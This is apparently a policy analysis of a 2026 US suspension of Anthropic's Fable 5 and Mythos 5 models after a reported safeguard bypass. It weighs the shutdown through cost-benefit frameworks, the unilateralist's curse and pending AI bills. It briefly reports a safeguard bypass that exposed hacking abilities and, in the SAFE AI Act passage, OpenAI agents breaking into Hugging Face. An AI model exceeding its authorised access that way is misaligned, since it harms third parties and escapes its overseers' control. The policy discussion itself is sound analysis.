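On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including senior people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 a few days later. The signatories argued that the ability in question was not unique to Anthropic's models, that the shutdown took tools away from defenders, and that the government should have acted through an open process.

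The claim that the ability was not unique had the most evidence. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. One of Amazon's results also included a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and signed the letter, said she had seen the report and that it described defensive work. Most other people had to rely on her account or Anthropic's.

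The signatories claimed more than this evidence supports. SC Media quotes their letter as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. The signatories' claim also weakens their complaint about the harm to defenders, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them and lose little.

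Both complaints can be right if they refer to different abilities. The ability Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was common, but the full ability of Mythos 5 was not. Stamos said only the Mythos models could go from showing that a flaw existed to carrying out a complete attack unaided. Ordinary customers had never had that ability, so they lost only a better general model and went back to older ones. The vetted partners lost more, but perhaps only the difference between Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

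Exempting the partners on the first day would have prevented most of the harm to defence. The government might have had a reason to refuse if it thought the China-linked group had got in through a partner, but it never said so.

Few people disputed the complaint about process, because the government confirmed part of it. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* reported that the letter asked officials to consult industry and academia, make rules democratically, enforce them openly with time to fix problems, and restrict models no more than public safety requires. In July the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that he considered none necessary, because the type of letter the government had used does not need the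 sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give for export licences. He denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

### How each framework judges the suspension

In the worked example, hosted access was worth 60 units before counting the risk of catastrophe. If the benefits arrive evenly over a year, switching the model off for 18 days loses about 3 of those units. A catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, so the shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. A utilitarian official with a credible warning on 12 June and no time to check it might well have approved a pause, especially since Anthropic could switch the model back on later.

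The case for continuing the pause was weaker than the case for starting it. A pause reduces risk only if attackers can't do the same thing with another model. Anthropic said on the first evening that they could, and the government could have tested this claim within days. If the claim was true, each further day of the pause did some harm and prevented almost none, unless officials had found other gaps in the safeguards.

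The harm from the shutdown also extended beyond the 18 days. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Alan Woodward, a British professor of cybersecurity, said the restriction would put people off relying on American companies and help Chinese ones take the market. Nolan cites the policy researcher Ben Murphy, who worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about what their models can do. If these effects did another 30 units of harm, the shutdown would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.33 points, about eleven times the earlier figure.

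A utilitarian would count people abroad equally with people at home. Al Carns, a British MP, said British hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the United States should care about foreign users even for selfish reasons, since an attack on a large European bank would hurt American banks that deal with it.

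Security-first reasoning gives different answers depending on what triggers the limit. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mainly distinguishes between controlling a model because it gives adversaries something new and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability at all. A ceiling on added risk is the first kind of control, and it would have allowed Fable 5 to stay online if the bypass gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Under the second kind, the existence of similar models makes no difference.

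Hoefer expects agencies to gradually move towards controlling abilities as such, which is easier to administer because officials can test one model without knowing what every other model can do. He also takes seriously the argument that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strongest for open weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at any time, but a rival that had already trained a copy on its answers would keep the copy.

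If the bypass alone was the problem, neither trigger explains what the government did. A rule against the ability that Amazon exposed would also have covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. The government was more likely applying a limit to what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. A security-first official can defend such a limit, but a company can't comply unless the government tells it what the limit is.

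Another test in Floyd's theory of emergency measures is whether the government had tried something milder first. Officials said they had spent hours asking. Anthropic and the government then spent about two weeks on the new filter, so a few hours was little time to find a solution. But if Amodei refused even to attempt one, as Sacks said, the milder option had already failed.

### The case for state control

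A government may know things about attackers that a developer can't. Intelligence agencies can learn that a foreign service has stolen a password or is preparing an attack, and sometimes can't reveal this without exposing their source. This is a good reason to let the state stop a release in an emergency, but a weaker reason for not telling the company why, because officials can privately brief a few cleared employees or a judge.

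A government also has authority over more than one company. Anthropic can guard its own models, but it can't make a competitor do the same. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and said that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

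Commercial interest is another reason for governments to control release. In the worked example, full release is worth 80 units before counting the risk of catastrophe, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 0.8%. A company that collected all 80 units but expected to bear only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe would accept a risk of up to 8%.

Officials can be biased against release, because voters will blame them for an attack but will rarely hear about a flaw that nobody repaired. An official who counted only half of the 140 units of benefit would see a net gain of 10 after subtracting the harm from small attacks, and would oppose release once the risk reached 0.1%. Moving the decision from companies to the state may therefore replace one bias with another.

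Companies that support regulation still have an interest in what it requires. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process. In October, a draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than under existing law.

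### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased companies could release too many dangerous models. Suppose five developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and releasing any of these models would do more harm than good. Each developer judges this honestly but has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The most optimistic developer therefore decides for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

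The table compares ways of making the decision when every decision-maker has the same 10% chance of error in either direction.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful ability comes out | Chance that a beneficial one stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| One government decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five authorities can block it | 0.001% | 41% |
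| A majority of five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A single government does much better than five developers acting alone at preventing harmful releases, but it blocks one beneficial release in ten. If several authorities can each block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, so the unilateralist's curse works in reverse and more beneficial releases are blocked. Majority voting keeps both kinds of mistake below 1% if the voters judge independently, but five companies that read the same test results may all make the same mistake.

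The unilateralist's curse matters most for open weights, because a single mistaken publication is permanent, while a mistaken block can be reversed. A company can also reverse the mistaken release of a hosted model, so the argument supports state control of Fable 5 less strongly than state control of an equally capable downloadable model. A US licence also can't bind a Chinese developer. If foreign companies are the most likely to release a dangerous capability, a national veto reduces the number of people who can make the mistake but doesn't stop those most likely to make it.

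### The case against state control

The state has its own interest in hacking tools. Under the June order, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for review, and the government can see a powerful model before hospitals or software makers do. The NSA spies by exploiting software flaws (WannaCry reportedly used exploits stolen from it), so it has a reason to delay a model that would help others find those flaws. No public evidence suggests that this conflict of interest affected the June decision, which the Commerce Department announced, but it is still a good reason to give power over releases to a body that does no spying.

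A government can also use its power to punish a company. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had objected to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it was challenging the label in court when the export controls arrived. Sacks denied that the dispute and the controls were connected. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he could not tell whether the controls were an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery." The secrecy made it hard for Anthropic to prove retaliation or for the government to disprove it.

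The department's legal authority was doubtful too. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had held that using software over the internet is not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests they thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

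The government may also lack the staff to test every advanced model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, CAISI would have about two models to examine at any time if each review took 30 days, and about six with the 90-day window that Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed.

### What the encryption controls did

According to Scientific American, US controls on encryption exports in the 1990s created an awkward split between what people could use at home and what companies could share abroad. Swire sees the same pattern in the order against Anthropic, which also based its restrictions on nationality.

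Software companies responded to the encryption export rules by giving foreign customers a version with weaker encryption. Many programs still supported the weaker encryption long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick some web browsers and websites into using it and then break it. The rules were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also left people in the United States less secure.

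The comparison with encryption has limits. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas a flaw-finding model can also be used to break into a hospital's systems. Anyone with a textbook could write an encryption program, but very few companies can train a model like Mythos 5, so controls on it could work better, at least while foreign developers remain behind. The comparison is more relevant to the everyday programming that Fable 5 did for its customers. The order stopped this work along with everything else, although it gave attackers little help.

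### Who has the right to decide

Even a company that makes good decisions may lack the right to make them for everyone. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* makes this objection to Project Glasswing. Anthropic alone was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked something in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed by the mistake "never had a say."

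Schneier accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and thinks it sensible to begin with the makers of the most widely used software. But models do best on code similar to their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. They are probably weaker on medical devices and industrial controls, where a skilled attacker could add the missing expertise. Schneier would therefore give access to more specialists in those fields and to academic researchers, though he doesn't call for general release. He asks for independent audits and published performance figures so that society can judge these decisions, and he expects regulation eventually.

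By that standard, the government's decision in June was hardly better than Anthropic's in April. Officials have a claim to authority that no company has, because voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it. But voters and courts can only use those powers sensibly if they know what the government decided and why. The June decision came in a private letter based on unpublished evidence, so it gave the public no more say than Anthropic's list of partners did.

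People outside the United States have even less influence. They can't vote for the officials who set American export controls, yet the order affected them most directly. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Control by one government may therefore push other countries to build their own models or use open ones, which that government can't control.

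Clear rules would help under either arrangement. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Because the first criterion measures marginal risk, the bypass that led to the shutdown would probably score low on it. But the companies that wrote the scale also sell the models, so a government would have reason to check their scores or set its own.

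### From private requests to bills in Congress

On the day the government let Mythos 5 return to some partners, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step toward wider release. Sobhan quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI complied without receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order. A company that knows about those tools can hardly treat the review as voluntary.

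The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government did not publish it. Participating companies could presumably read the rules, but customers and rivals could not.

In late September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an agreement with the industry. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But by December a White House body called the SI Force had given the leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

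In September, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would create a more formal process. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court, which would meet one of the main objections to the June order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and that the draft would override state AI laws.

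By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to oversee tests of advanced models and block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference from the others |
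|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

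The MONITOR Act comes closest to a presumption against release, because a model stays off the market until somebody approves it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect codify the administration's existing practice. If they are right, the licensing that Sacks warned about in May already existed by the end of the year, and the bill would mainly add published rules.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since its introduction. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original in July, and Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. It would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The bill has no binding standards, so it leaves most of the choice between a utilitarian and a security-first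 approach to whoever decides that a model is too dangerous.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published in November by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines the SAFE AI Act. The draft covers a danger that the June order left out by having evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before it sells them. The earlier test matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any public release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company would then bear more of the harm it causes, which would bring its own calculation closer to a utilitarian one.

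If the government had evaluators inside the companies, it would have better evidence than it had on 12 June, when it acted on a report from one of Anthropic's partners. But officials would also learn early about the strongest hacking tools in the country, so it matters whether the law separates the evaluators from the agencies that would like to use those tools.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it on 4 December 2026, most of the tests and standards meant to guide those halts would not have been in force until June 2028.
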